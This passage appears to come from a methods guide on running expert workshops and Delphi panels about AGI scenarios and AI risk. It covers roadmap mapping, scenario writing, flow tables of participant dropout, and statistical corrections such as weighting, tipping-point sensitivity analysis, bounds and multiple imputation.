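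In the second session, one group works forwards from today's technology while another works backwards from different visions of AGI. In the third, participants connect the two groups' work, vote on what to keep and look for gaps, and in the last they add a layer of milestones. Afterwards someone has to turn a wall of paper and ribbon into a digital file, possibly drawing the final map by hand because no software automates this.

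A map of 40 scenarios, a typical size, has 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible links, counting each direction separately. Even if the experts spent all 16 hours on links, they would have about 37 seconds for each. In practice they draw the links that occur to them, so two scenarios may be unconnected because the experts saw no relation between them or because nobody considered that pair. Organisers can reduce this ambiguity by choosing the 20 or 30 most important pairs and asking the group to record a decision on each, even if the decision is "no link".

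Gruetzemacher and Paradice tried the method in one development workshop with early-career AGI researchers, most of whom found it very valuable. They recommended further tests and a workshop with leading experts. Gruetzemacher's doctoral dissertation the following year, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), developed and demonstrated two new mapping methods. Its abstract lists forecasts and a research agenda among the results, but no completed expert map of the paths to AGI. There is therefore still little evidence that the method would have succeeded where the 2009 workshop did not.

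A different approach is to define the possible states of each factor and combine them into complete scenarios, which is called general morphological analysis. The author of *AI Alternative Futures*, a graduate student, planned to do this with 14 factors that had three or four states each, 47 states in all. For the total to be 47, five factors must have four states and nine must have three. A scenario takes one state from each factor, so the number of scenarios is:

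4⁵ × 3⁹ = 20,155,392

The student's figure of 15,116,544 scenarios would be right for 46 states. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, another version of the project, had 13 factors and 43 states, which still makes about five million scenarios.

Nobody can read millions of scenarios, so analysts check pairs of states instead. If two states cannot occur together, they discard every scenario that contains both. With 47 states there are 1,024 pairs to check, and those judgments can screen 20 million scenarios. That is still a lot of work, roughly as much as the largest cross-impact example.

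The student gave volunteers an easier task, ranking the states of each factor by how plausible they were and how much good or harm they might do. Because the full survey was long, the student also offered two shorter versions that took less than five minutes each, and every question was optional. The student later called the questions rather ambiguous and said it was hard to do such a project in six months. Even with clearer wording, the survey would not have shown which states could occur together, because someone who ranks "fast progress" and "strong international cooperation" separately has not said whether the two are compatible. The student was to build the scenarios from the rankings with a clustering program.

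### Writing scenarios instead of mapping them

A workshop can avoid most of these links by having people write stories. In 2024 the forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-organiser, Griffin, ran a workshop in which each participant wrote a separate scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Participants then reviewed and revised the scenarios in groups of three. To guide the discussion, they imagined that a colleague's scenario had come true up to a certain stage, then estimated when superintelligence would arrive and how likely humanity was to lose power to AI or to have a good future.

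Participants each wrote their own scenario, so they didn't have to agree on a shared one. Twenty-three of them filled in the feedback form, and nearly all of those thought the workshop was a good use of their time. Six participants agreed to share their scenarios publicly, three of them anonymously, so at most about a quarter of the participants' scenarios became public. The others may well have finished theirs but preferred to keep them private, especially if they worked in the AI industry. Organisers who want a public set of scenarios should agree on permission and anonymity with participants before anyone starts writing.

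Participants generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and the organisers thought a future workshop might do better to concentrate on writing. A later version for a student group had two hours of reading and discussion, then four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. Its organisers considered it an improvement to drop the probability questions, but they added forecasts for seven AI benchmarks. They later concluded that about three would have been enough, unless people had much more time.

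The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, described a different approach in 2025. Its staff wrote a set of scenarios for policymakers and asked 20 experts to comment. The staff began with 25 factors, although their published lists contain only 22, and kept nine that they could treat as yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations, far fewer than the student faced.

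Staff then removed combinations that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they left out an arms race between the US and China in a world without automated AI research. They describe four exclusions. Two of these overlap and together leave 5 out of every 8 combinations, while the others leave 7 out of 8 and 3 out of 4:

512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210

If there were no other exclusions, staff went from 210 combinations to about ten narratives by grouping similar ones and deciding which mattered most for policy. Most of the narrowing from there therefore depended on their judgment. One of the four exclusions was also a choice of emphasis. Staff left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable AI models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policymakers. A reader who counted the scenarios to see how probable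 misuse is would be misled. (The published code for this exclusion appears to be the wrong way round, a slip that outsiders can catch only because the Centre published its rules.)

The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed the scenarios in November. Some key people could not attend, and a few who had agreed to take part did not stay fully involved. Until April 2025, staff collected written comments and held separate calls with some of those who had missed the sessions. The project probably missed some useful criticism because of these absences, but they could not stop the work because a draft already existed. Staff had assumed an arms race would lead to open conflict, but after hearing other views they added an ending with a long standoff.

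The process took eight months, and AI changed in the meantime. Staff added another ending after Chinese developers released competitive open models. They acknowledge making some of the latest updates without structured feedback from outside experts.

### Planning backwards from the deliverable

Before inviting anyone, organisers should decide on the smallest deliverable they would publish. For scenarios, FoAM, an arts and research network, suggests having all participants agree on a short outline that captures the essence of each one. Small groups or volunteers can write the full stories later. For a roadmap, the minimum could be a list of milestones, noting where the experts disagree about their order. The 2009 group could have produced this, since its members knew that they disagreed about the order and why.

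Preparing material before the workshop saves time that groups otherwise spend deciding where to start. *Does the facilitator of a scenario development activity need substantive knowledge* (Wright and Cairns, 2019) recommends interviewing each main participant separately beforehand to find out which issues concern them. The interviews also reveal disagreements while the organisers can still change the question. Preparing a full draft saves more time than interviewing, but experts may correct the draft's details without challenging its assumptions. To reduce this risk, organisers can ask each expert for half a page of ideas before showing them the draft, or circulate two drafts that contradict each other.

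If organisers collect work at every stage, they will still have it if the workshop overruns. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 6*, a training manual from the Canadian government's foresight organisation, allows one to one and a half days for scenario work. It recommends a computer and a large screen in each breakout room so that groups can write as they go. Everyone can then see the wording while there is still time to object. The table shows how organisers might apply this to a one-day workshop with 12 experts in four groups.

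| Time | Task | What the organisers collect |
|---|---|---|
| Week before | Each expert describes one possible future | 12 half-page sketches |
| Hour 1 | The whole group chooses four futures to develop | The choice, with votes and objections |
| Hours 2 and 3 | Each group of three outlines one future | Four skeletons |
| Hour 4 | Groups exchange skeletons and criticise them | Written objections to each |
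| Hours 5 and 6 | Groups revise and write out their scenarios | Four drafts |
| Two weeks later | A one-hour call to settle open points | Approved text and any dissent |

This plan produces the smallest acceptable deliverable, four scenarios, in the first three hours. If the discussion overruns after that, the scenarios will be less polished and lack some detail.

Each group also needs a named scribe who is not leading the discussion. SPC, a development organisation for the Pacific region, advises organisers to brief facilitators beforehand and, where possible, to provide a note taker to support them. The scribe should record who proposed each important link or event and whether anyone objected, and read the result back before the group moves on. A photograph of the sticky notes is a poor substitute, because a note that says "regulation" could mean that regulation causes the next event, prevents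 it or merely comes first. Experts who take notes have less chance to speak, so organisers should pay for scribes or bring their own staff.

Organisers should schedule follow-up sessions with the experts before the workshop begins. The 2009 participants continued their discussions long afterwards, which is partly how the 2012 article came about, but few groups will do this without a date and a specific task. Experts will agree much more readily to a call to approve four pages than to an open-ended request to help finish the report. The call also gives quieter participants another chance to disagree. If the follow-up comes months later, experts may want to rewrite the scenarios to reflect recent news, so organisers should agree on a cut-off date for new developments.

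### When facilitators finish the work

If a workshop ends before the roadmap or scenario set is complete, the facilitators usually finish it. This is often the only practical solution, but it can be expensive. If a scenario takes a day to write and check, ten take two working weeks, and a facilitator who doesn't know AI well may need longer. A language model can fill the gaps in minutes, which saves money but makes it even less clear whose judgment the result represents.

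The parts of a roadmap that facilitators complete are likely to be the ones that the experts disagreed on or found too difficult, and they may be the most important parts. Suppose experts draw 36 links between milestones and the facilitators later add 12 to join up the separate pieces. The facilitators have added only a quarter of the links, but every route from the present to AGI might pass through one of those links. A reader would assume that the panel had agreed on a complete path.

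Some methods also give the facilitator this role during the workshop. In the third session of Gruetzemacher and Paradice's mapping process, small groups fill gaps in the map. The facilitator then connects the new pieces without the participants' input, because Gruetzemacher and Paradice consider the connections self-evident. Many probably are, but experts who disagree about how AI will develop may not find the same connections obvious, and they would need only a few minutes to check them.

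Researchers often write the scenarios themselves and ask others to respond. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues reviewed 59 studies that used scenarios to explore new technologies, and sorted them by how much influence participants had. In 21 studies participants only ranked the scenarios or gave similar feedback, and in 13 they could change what the researchers had drafted. In another 22 they helped to create the scenarios or had at least an equal say in the process. The remaining three had no outside participants. None of these arrangements is wrong, but "developed with experts" could describe most of them, so a report should state which one it used. By this classification, the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations could change the scenarios but did not create them.

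A single statement about authorship is not enough if different people wrote different parts. Organisers can mark each scenario, or each link on a map, with one of four labels:

- **Group:** the whole panel discussed and accepted it.
- **Subgroup:** named or numbered participants wrote it, and the others did not review it.
- **Organisers, confirmed:** the organisers added it, and a stated number of experts approved it.
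- **Organisers, unconfirmed:** the organisers added it, and no expert has approved it.

On a map, solid lines can show links the experts made and dashed lines can show links the organisers added. In a written scenario, a note at the end of each section is less distracting than a label on every sentence. Organisers should also keep the version from when the experts left, so that anyone can compare it with the published one.

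Organisers should not count a missing reply as approval. If they email a completed map to 20 experts and nine approve it, they should report those numbers rather than say the panel endorsed it. They should ask specifically about the additions, because a busy expert may glance at a large diagram, recognise their own contribution and reply that it looks fine. With 12 added links, a form with "agree", "disagree" and "don't know" beside each would take only a few minutes.

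Sometimes it is better to leave a gap in the roadmap. If the experts could not agree on whether one milestone leads to another, a line with a question mark and a short account of both positions is more accurate than a link the facilitator chose. The roadmap will look less finished, but policymakers will be able to see where the experts disagreed.

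## Checking whether the losses changed the result

A panel that has lost people may still give the right answer. Organisers can test this with five checks, mostly on data they already hold. Readers can do some of these themselves if the published report gives enough counts.

### The flow table

A flow table shows how many people reached each step. The one below covers two Delphi studies whose panels drew up guidelines for reporting other studies. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) is about consensus methods in health research. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) presents a guideline called DELPHISTAR.

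| Step | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 133 | 1,072 |
| Invitation deliverable | no figure | 934 |
| Agreed to take part | 72 | no separate step |
| Completed round 1 | 58 | 91 |
| Completed round 2 | 54 | 69 |
| Completed round 3 | 51 | 56 |

Completion and response rates depend on which group they are measured against. The 51 people who finished the ACCORD study were 88% of those who completed the first round, 71% of those who had agreed to take part and 38% of those invited. Gargon and colleagues analysed response rates only for second rounds, because some of the studies they examined had calculated the first-round rate from invitations and others from acceptances.

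A table can also start too late. The one in *Beyond the canvas*, a Delphi study on artistic talent, begins with 120 panel members contacted and 120 responses, so readers cannot tell whether anyone declined earlier. It does give reasons for the nine people who missed the second round: five had no time, three had personal reasons and one had lost interest.

Reporting counts lets readers catch mistakes they could miss with percentages alone. *A Delphi survey to determine how educational interventions for evidence-based practice should be reported* gives response rates of 94%, 97% and 97% for its last three rounds. With about 35 people on the panel, that means only four absences, so at least 30 of the final 34 members should have answered every round, but the paper gives 27. Its table also lists 27 respondents in the last round, which is 79% of 34, so the final 97% is probably an error.

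Each question needs its own row showing how many experts saw it, how many answered, how many ticked "don't know" and how many left it blank. In *How public health authorities can use pathogen genomics in health protection practice*, 14 experts answered the first round, but seven of its 20 questions had fewer than eight answers. Even in the DELPHISTAR results, readers have to work out some of these counts themselves. For one item in the last round, Niederberger's team reports 33 votes in favour, or 67%, which implies that only 49 of the 56 panellists rated it.

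### Invited and responding experts

The next check is whether the people who responded resemble those invited. AI Impacts checked this by looking up public information on samples of both groups. Organisers can avoid that work by recording each person's employer, country and field when they draw up the invitation list.

Comparing the people who were invited with those who took part requires the same information about both groups. Gattrell and colleagues invited people in Africa, Asia, Oceania and South America but received few responses, and 81% of their first-round panel lived and worked in Europe or North America. They do not report how many invitations went to each continent, so readers cannot compare acceptance rates.

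Counting countries can exaggerate the loss. The 1,072 people invited to the DELPHISTAR study came from 47 countries, and the 91 who responded in the first round came from 22. The smaller group would have covered fewer countries even if chance alone had decided who replied. Comparing each country's or region's share of the invitees with its share of the respondents is a better measure.

Organisers can then estimate how much an imbalance matters:

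shift in the average ≈ (share among respondents − share among those invited) × difference in average answers

Suppose industry staff make up 30% of the people invited but 15% of the respondents, and their answers average ten points lower than everyone else's. Their underrepresentation raises the overall average by about 1.5 points (−0.15 × −10).

The most useful traits are those most closely related to the opinion being surveyed. For a panel on AI risk, whether someone has signed a public statement about the danger is probably more informative than their age or job title. Organisers should record this before they send invitations, so that knowing who replied does not influence how they classify people.

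### Early and late responders

If organisers know little about the people who never replied, they can compare those who answered immediately with those who answered only after a reminder. Say they invite 100 experts. Twenty answer immediately and put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% on average, and another 20 answer after a reminder and average 8%. The survey's average is therefore 10%. If the other 60 would have answered like the late responders, the average for all 100 would be 8.8%. If the decline would have continued, with those 60 averaging 4%, the overall average would be 6.4%.

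Both calculations assume that people who never answer are similar to late responders, or a more extreme version of them. That is plausible for people who are just busy, but less so for people who object to the questions, as Hubert Dreyfus did when he refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. Reminders would not persuade such people to answer late, so early and late answers could show no difference even if the survey missed every principled sceptic.

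In an AI survey, late responders may also have seen more news than early ones, as in the last days of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. If their forecasts are higher, the news might be the reason, and the difference would be weak evidence about the people who never replied.

### Leavers and stayers

Organisers have better evidence about experts who leave after the first round, because they can compare the leavers' first answers with those of the people who stayed. Webbe, Duffy and colleagues (2019) did this in *Core outcomes in neonatology*, a study of what trials of newborn care should measure. Of the 414 people who started, 173 completed the final round. Former patients and parents made up 59% of the starters but only 31% of the finishers, and this group's first-round scores correlated much less strongly with the doctors' scores (0.51) than the researchers' scores did (0.96).

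Participants in the first round scored 104 possible outcomes, such as survival or hearing loss. Those who later dropped out scored 19 of them significantly differently from those who stayed. For 17 of these, the difference would not have changed whether the outcome met the inclusion criteria. The team took the other two to a final meeting, where participants discussed them before voting.

Webbe's team checked whether the losses affected a decision as well as whether the scores differed. Their approach is a good example for expert panels on AI, which could check whether the answers of experts who dropped out would have changed the order of the panel's top five risks.

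Webbe and colleagues compared people who took part only in the first round with people who took part in all three. This left out at least 32 people who started the second round but not the third. Participants first saw the group's scores in the second round, so anyone who dropped out because of that feedback would have been in the omitted group. Organisers who want to know whether feedback drives dissenters away should analyse people who leave after seeing it separately.

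With a small panel, a graph may be more useful than a statistical test. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* plotted each participant's average first-round score, grouped by whether they completed the second round, with a separate plot for each type of participant. This makes a cluster of low-scoring leavers easy to see. But averaging over questions can hide differences that cancel out, so the most important questions each need their own plot. For example, if the leavers' answers were 20 points higher on job losses and 20 points lower on extinction, their overall average would look normal.

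Comparing the characteristics of people who left and people who finished is not enough to tell whether dropout changed the result. *Defining terminology and outcome measures for evaluating overdose response technology* has a helpful table comparing the nine people who left with the 14 who finished. Their average ages were 46.2 and 45.5, and the two groups had similar shares of white panellists. None of this shows whether the two groups preferred the same terms, which the panel had been asked to choose.

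### People who answered every round

The last check is to recalculate the results using only the experts who answered every round. Two rounds with the same number of respondents may not include the same people. The pathogen genomics study had 14 respondents in its first round, 12 in its second and 14 in its third, so at most 12 answered all three. Eight respondents in the first round used genomic data but did not produce it, compared with nine in the third, so unless someone's role changed, at least one person in the third round had missed the first.

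Following the same people makes it possible to separate changes of mind from composition effects. Let *A*₁ be everyone's average in the first round. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the stayers' averages in the first and second rounds. If nobody new joins, the second-round average is *S*₂, so the change in the group's average is *S*₂ − *A*₁. Subtracting *S*₁ and adding it back gives:

change in group average = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + (*S*₁ − *A*₁)

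The first bracket is the average revision among stayers, and the second is the composition effect.

Suppose that in the first round, 12 experts on a panel of 20 put the chance of some catastrophe at 10% and the other eight put it at 40%. Four of those eight then leave, and nobody changes their mind.

| | Round 1 (20 experts) | Round 2 (16 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who say 10% | 12 | 12 |
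| Experts who say 40% | 8 | 4 |
| Mean | 22% | 17.5% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation | 14.7 points | 13.0 points |
| Share who say 10% | 60% | 75% |

The formula gives:

change = (17.5 − 17.5) + (17.5 − 22) = 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 points

The estimate fell only because the makeup of the panel changed. Without the split, a reader would see a lower estimate and a smaller spread, and might conclude that discussion had reassured the pessimists and brought the panel closer together.

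The panel might even declare a consensus, because agreement reaches exactly 75% when four people leave. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that this was the median threshold. The panel's 80% retention rate also looks acceptable. *Development and Validation of the Midwifery Interventions Classification for a Salutogenic Approach* cites *The COMET Handbook* for the view that a response rate of about 80% is acceptable in each group of participants. That standard would reveal the problem only if the organisers had treated the eight pessimists as a separate group, with 50% retention.

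A composition effect can also cancel out a real change. If the 12 optimists had raised their estimates from 10% to 16% while the same four pessimists left, the average would have stayed at 22%. The stayers' average revision would have been +4.5 points and the composition effect −4.5 points. A reader given only the two averages would see no change.

Some panels gain members too. In at least 21 of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the last round had more participants than the first. If *A*₂ is the average of everyone in the second round, newcomers add a third term:

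change = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + (*S*₁ − *A*₁) + (*A*₂ − *S*₂)

The results for people who answered every round are a good guide to how opinions changed, but not necessarily to what the original panel thought. In the example, those people average 17.5% in both rounds, which correctly shows that nobody changed their estimate, but the full panel's average was 22%.

Matching individual answers across rounds can also expose errors. The DELPHISTAR panellists reported having worked on an average of 9.5 Delphi studies each in the first round and 17.6 in the second. Dropout among less experienced people cannot explain this increase, because the 69 people in the second round came from the original 91 and together reported about 1,210 studies, while all 91 had reported only about 860. The standard deviation also rose from 9 to 63, and a single entry of more than 500 would account for both changes.

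### Why a non-significant test means little

In a small panel, finding no significant difference between the experts who left and those who stayed is weak evidence that dropout did no harm, but researchers often draw that conclusion from it.

Suppose 15 experts have the same mix of opinions as before, so that nine say 10% and six say 40%. Two experts leave, both from the group of six. If departures were random, the chance of this would be 6/15 × 5/14, or one in seven. That is well above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant. But their departure lowers the average from 22% to 19.2%.

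A significance test shows whether chance could easily have produced the pattern. Organisers have everyone's first-round answers, so they can work out how far the departures moved this panel's average just by subtracting the whole panel's first-round average from that of the members who stayed.

Comparing averages has the same problem. If five of 15 experts leave and answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of those who left and those who stayed must differ by about 18 points to be statistically significant. A true difference of ten points would be significant only about one time in five, even though losing those five experts would shift the panel's average by more than three points.

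Larger panels can also miss differences between people who drop out and people who stay, especially when researchers test many questions and set a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. In *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, 74 people rated one set of standards in the first round and 38 completed the second. The researchers compared those 38 with the 36 who did not and found no significant differences at a threshold of 0.001. With groups of that size, the averages would have had to differ by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large difference, to be significant.

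It is better to report the difference itself, a 95% interval and the resulting shift in the group's average. An interval from −8 to +28 points, for example, shows that the panel was too small to rule out a serious problem.

### News between rounds

The split separates the effect of people leaving from the effect of people revising their answers, but it can't show whether those who stayed revised because of the discussion or because of the news. Organisers who attribute the whole change to discussion will overstate what the panel learned from it.

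Survey software can help by recording when each person answers. Suppose 16 experts stay for a second round, and a major AI result comes out while the round is open. The ten who answer before the news raise their estimates by one point on average, and the six who answer afterwards raise theirs by an average of six. The average revision across all 16 is 2.9 points, but the difference between the two groups suggests that the news added about five points for those who saw it.

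This comparison uses how much each expert changed their answer instead of the final answer itself, so it does not matter if the late responders were more pessimistic all along. It does assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the news, which might be wrong if, for example, the late responders had spent longer reading the other experts' arguments. The software should save the time of each answer as well as the time of submission, because someone may start the form before the news and finish it a week later.

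Timestamps don't help if the news breaks between rounds, because everyone then answers the second round knowing about it. With a large enough panel, organisers can ask a randomly chosen group to answer again without seeing any feedback. That group's average revision is an estimate of the effect of news and second thoughts, and any extra revision in the rest of the panel is an estimate of the effect of feedback. If the panel is too small for this, organisers can ask everyone whether a recent event changed their answer and, if so, which one, although people are not always good at identifying what persuaded them.

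### What the reporting guidelines require

ACCORD has 35 items and DELPHISTAR has 38. Gattrell and colleagues did not intend ACCORD for research outside health, so DELPHISTAR fits AI panels better, but each covers things the other leaves out.

| Information | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Number invited | yes | yes |
| Number taking part in each round | yes | yes |
| Relevant characteristics of the panel in each round | yes | no |
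| Dates of each round | yes | no |
| Reminders and other incentives | yes | no |
| Results of each round | no | yes |
| Illustration of the process, such as a flow chart | no | yes |
| Comparison of leavers' and stayers' answers | no | no |
| Number of people who skipped each question | no | no |

Both guidelines require authors to discuss limitations, and ACCORD lists response rates and the panel's representativeness among the factors to consider. Authors could meet this requirement with a sentence admitting that some people dropped out, without doing any of the checks above. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* is more specific about the counts. For every round, authors should report how many people could have taken part and how many did.

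DELPHISTAR nearly included an item on how researchers handle refusals and dropouts, with analysis of nonresponse as one of its examples. Items needed support from 75% of the panel. This one received 41 of 56 votes (73%), one fewer than the item on illustrating the process, which just passed. By that stage the panel had itself lost 35 of its 91 first-round members. Niederberger and colleagues suggest that a future version could list items with between 60% and 75% support as desirable, which would include this one.

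An item on the dates of the study also failed, with 67%. This omission matters more for AI than for most health topics, because without dates readers cannot tell which models existed when the experts answered. Organisers of AI panels would do best to follow DELPHISTAR, add ACCORD's items on dates and panel characteristics, and report skipped questions and the answers of experts who dropped out, even though neither guideline requires this reporting.

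Researchers should commit to their checks before collecting data, so that they cannot choose whichever comparison looks most reassuring. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a health research paper, specified in advance that the characteristics of people who did and did not respond would be compared, and that dropout would be examined separately for each discipline.

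### How often studies report their losses

The available audits cover health research, where many Delphi studies omit even the basic counts. Urbanelli, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, checked 86 studies on ear, nose and throat medicine against DELPHISTAR:

- 54 (63%) gave the number of experts in each round
- 39 (45%) gave the results of each round
- 31 (36%) discussed their limitations
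- 23 (27%) illustrated the process

Only three of the 86 studies were good overall by the auditors' standard. Urbanelli and colleagues searched for them in September 2024, three weeks after DELPHISTAR was published, so the figures show what researchers report without the guideline. A later audit will have to establish whether the guideline changes this.

An older audit, *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators* (Boulkedid, Abdoul and colleagues, 2011), found a similar problem. Only 31 of the 80 studies it reviewed (39%) reported response rates for every round. Among those that did, the median response rate in the last round was 88%. The median for all 80 may well be lower, because researchers who lose half their panel have less reason to publish their response rate.

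## Correcting for missing experts and missing answers

Organisers who suspect that missing experts or answers have distorted a result can contact some of the people who didn't answer again, or estimate what they would have said. Contacting them is better, because every statistical correction depends on an assumption about answers that nobody has collected.

### Calling a random few

Following up with everyone who didn't respond is expensive, and it mostly brings in the most willing of them. In 1946 the statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz proposed choosing a random sample of nonrespondents and concentrating the follow-up on them. If everyone in the sample answers, their average estimates the average for all nonrespondents, which can then be used in the earlier formula for the true average.

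Suppose 60 of 200 invited experts respond to a survey and put the chance of some catastrophe at 12% on average. The organisers then phone 30 of the other 140, chosen at random, and all 30 answer, averaging 7%. The estimate for everyone invited is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 7, or 8.5%. If answers in both groups have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 1.9 for the original 60 alone. The follow-up calls therefore remove a bias of 3.5 points with almost no loss of precision.

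*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a large test of this method. Researchers wrote to about 100,000 nurses in California and 65,000 in Pennsylvania, and 27% and 39% responded, respectively. They then randomly sampled 1,300 nonrespondents and got 91% of them to answer by offering money and, above all, a shorter questionnaire.

In California, 10.6% of the nurses in the follow-up were men, compared with 6.0% of the original respondents, and a smaller share were white. The two groups still gave their hospitals the same average score, 2.18 on a four-point scale, and reported the same level of burnout. In Pennsylvania the hospital scores also matched, but the follow-up group reported slightly more burnout. Demographic differences between the groups are therefore a poor guide to whether their opinions differ.

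The method needs nearly everyone in the follow-up to answer. Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 people and got only three replies, although the form had just seven questions. Phone calls or payment might have worked better. Even a partly successful follow-up is useful. If 20 of the 30 experts in the example answered the phone, the share of invited experts with unknown views would fall from 70% to about 23%.

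On the call, it is enough to ask two questions, the main forecast question in its original wording and why the person did not take part. *Reporting Vaccine Complications*, a survey of obstetricians and gynaecologists, similarly sent a short letter with three of its questions to people who had ignored three reminders.

Experts can fail to respond for reasons that have little to do with their views. *Surveying End-of-Life Medical Decisions in France* (Legleye, Pennec and colleagues, 2016) reports a telephone campaign among doctors who had not returned a questionnaire about dying patients. Of the 1,189 who refused outright, 51% said they were too busy and only 2% found the subject too personal or sensitive. Among the 2,621 who said they were willing to take part, 42% had not known about the survey. Similarly, an AI researcher whose spam filter caught the invitation counts as a nonrespondent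 but has no particular reason to think differently from the people who answered.

Phoning experts can change their answers, though. The French doctors who responded online reported less use of drugs to hasten death than those who responded on paper, perhaps because different doctors chose each format or because the format affected what they were willing to report. An expert may also give a more cautious probability to a caller than on a web form. Organisers can check for this by phoning a few people who have already answered online.

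Large surveys also use random follow-up to save money. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey twice limited its phone calls to a random part of the sample and adjusted the weights to compensate. A small expert panel rarely needs to do this. If four people have left a panel of 20, the organisers can call all of them.

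### Weighting the people who stayed

If the calls fail, organisers can give more weight to people who resemble the missing ones. Each person's weight is one divided by the retention rate of their group:

weighted average = sum of (weight × answer) ÷ sum of weights

In the 20-person panel from the previous section, all 12 experts who said 10% stayed, so each has a weight of 1. Four of the eight who said 40% stayed, a retention rate of one half, so each has a weight of 2. The result is:

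(12 × 1 × 10 + 4 × 2 × 40) ÷ (12 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 440 ÷ 20 = 22%

Weighting restores the panel's original average of 22%, whereas the unweighted average of those who stayed is 17.5%. It assumes that the four experts who left would still agree with the four from the same group who stayed. If those who left have since moved to 60%, perhaps because of the same news that made them too busy to answer, the true average is 26%, but the weighted average is still 22%.

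Weighting also requires choosing the right groups. Suppose the panel has ten academics and ten industry staff, with six optimists and four pessimists in each profession, and two pessimists in each then drop out. Retention is 80% in both professions, so weighting by profession gives everyone the same weight and leaves the average at 17.5%. Grouping experts by their first-round answers is better, but this isn't possible for people who never responded.

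The main limit on weighting for nonresponse is that it can miss bias from traits the researchers did not measure. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on an early AI Impacts survey, the researchers could rule out a large bias only from the demographic traits they had measured, and weighting by those traits would have the same limit.

Large weights also make a result depend on very few people. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 16 people who stayed, it is 20² ÷ 28, or about 14. If all eight pessimists had left, there would be no pessimists' answers to weight. If only one had stayed, that person would have a weight of 8, or 40% of the total, and the effective sample size would be about 5.

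### How large a hidden difference would matter

Instead of assuming that leavers resemble stayers, organisers can ask how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. Assume that each of the four leavers would now give their first-round answer plus δ points. The panel's average becomes:

(12 × 10 + 4 × 40 + 4 × (40 + δ)) ÷ 20 = 22 + 0.2δ

Suppose the organisers want to report that the panel puts the risk below 25%. That claim fails if δ reaches 15, which means the experts who left would now have to answer 55% or more. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a guide to missing answers in patient questionnaires, calls this value of δ the tipping point and recommends comparing it with the smallest difference that matters in practice.

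The hidden difference δ is multiplied by the share of people missing, so the same δ shifts the average more than four times as far when 85% of people don't respond.

Medical researchers have used this test for years. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) stressed the importance of some form of sensitivity analysis. For a trial of speech therapies, *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial* committed the researchers in advance to calling their results equivocal if a plausible δ could overturn them. Researchers running an AI panel could easily make the same commitment.

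Choosing a plausible size for δ is harder. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* found nine trials that had used a δ, only two of which justified its size. For an expert panel, the best evidence is a handful of follow-up calls to experts who dropped out. Failing that, organisers can look at how much the experts who stayed revised their answers. If none of them moved by more than five points, an average move of 15 points among those who left is unlikely, unless they left because their views were changing.

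The starting point for δ matters too. Troendle, Sur and colleagues (2025) found it critical to account for each person's last recorded answer in *Sensitivity Analyses for Missing in Repeatedly Measured Outcome Data*. If the organisers had started from the stayers' average of 17.5% instead of the leavers' 40%, a δ of zero would have reproduced the composition effect they were trying to remove.

### With no assumption at all

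A probability must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how wrong the average can be. If all four leavers would now say 0%, the panel's average is 14%. If they would all say 100%, it is 34%. In general, with a share *m* missing and an observed average *R*:

lowest possible average = (1 − *m*) × *R* + *m* × lowest possible answer

highest possible average = (1 − *m*) × *R* + *m* × highest possible answer

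The table shows what each method gives for the same panel.

| Method | What it assumes the four leavers would say | Panel average |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers only | 17.5% on average | 17.5% |
| Inverse-retention weights | 40% | 22% |
| Shift with δ = 20 | 60% | 26% |
| Bounds | anything from 0% to 100% | 14% to 34% |

The bounds cannot be wrong, but they are often too wide to use. For a probability, the gap between them in percentage points equals the percentage of people missing. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9%, and with 85% missing, the average for everyone invited could be anywhere from about 1% to 86%. Neither extreme is likely, so the organisers of such a survey have to defend a narrower range by justifying their assumptions about δ.

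### Filling in skipped questions

An expert who skips one question has usually answered others, and organisers can use those answers to estimate the missing one. The simplest method fills each gap with a single best guess, but the analysis then treats the guess as a real answer and understates the uncertainty. *The Influence of Missing Data on Disabilities in Patients* explains the usual remedy, multiple imputation. A statistical model predicts a range of likely values for each gap, and the analyst draws from that range several times, completing a new dataset each time. The analyst then calculates the result for each dataset and averages the results.

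The uncertainty has two parts, one within each completed dataset and one between them. With *M* datasets:

total variance = average variance within datasets + (1 + 1/*M*) × variance between their results

Suppose five completed datasets give average ratings of 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3 and 4.4, each with a standard error of 0.25. The overall average is 4.14, and its standard error is about 0.34. Filling the gaps only once would have given a standard error of 0.25.

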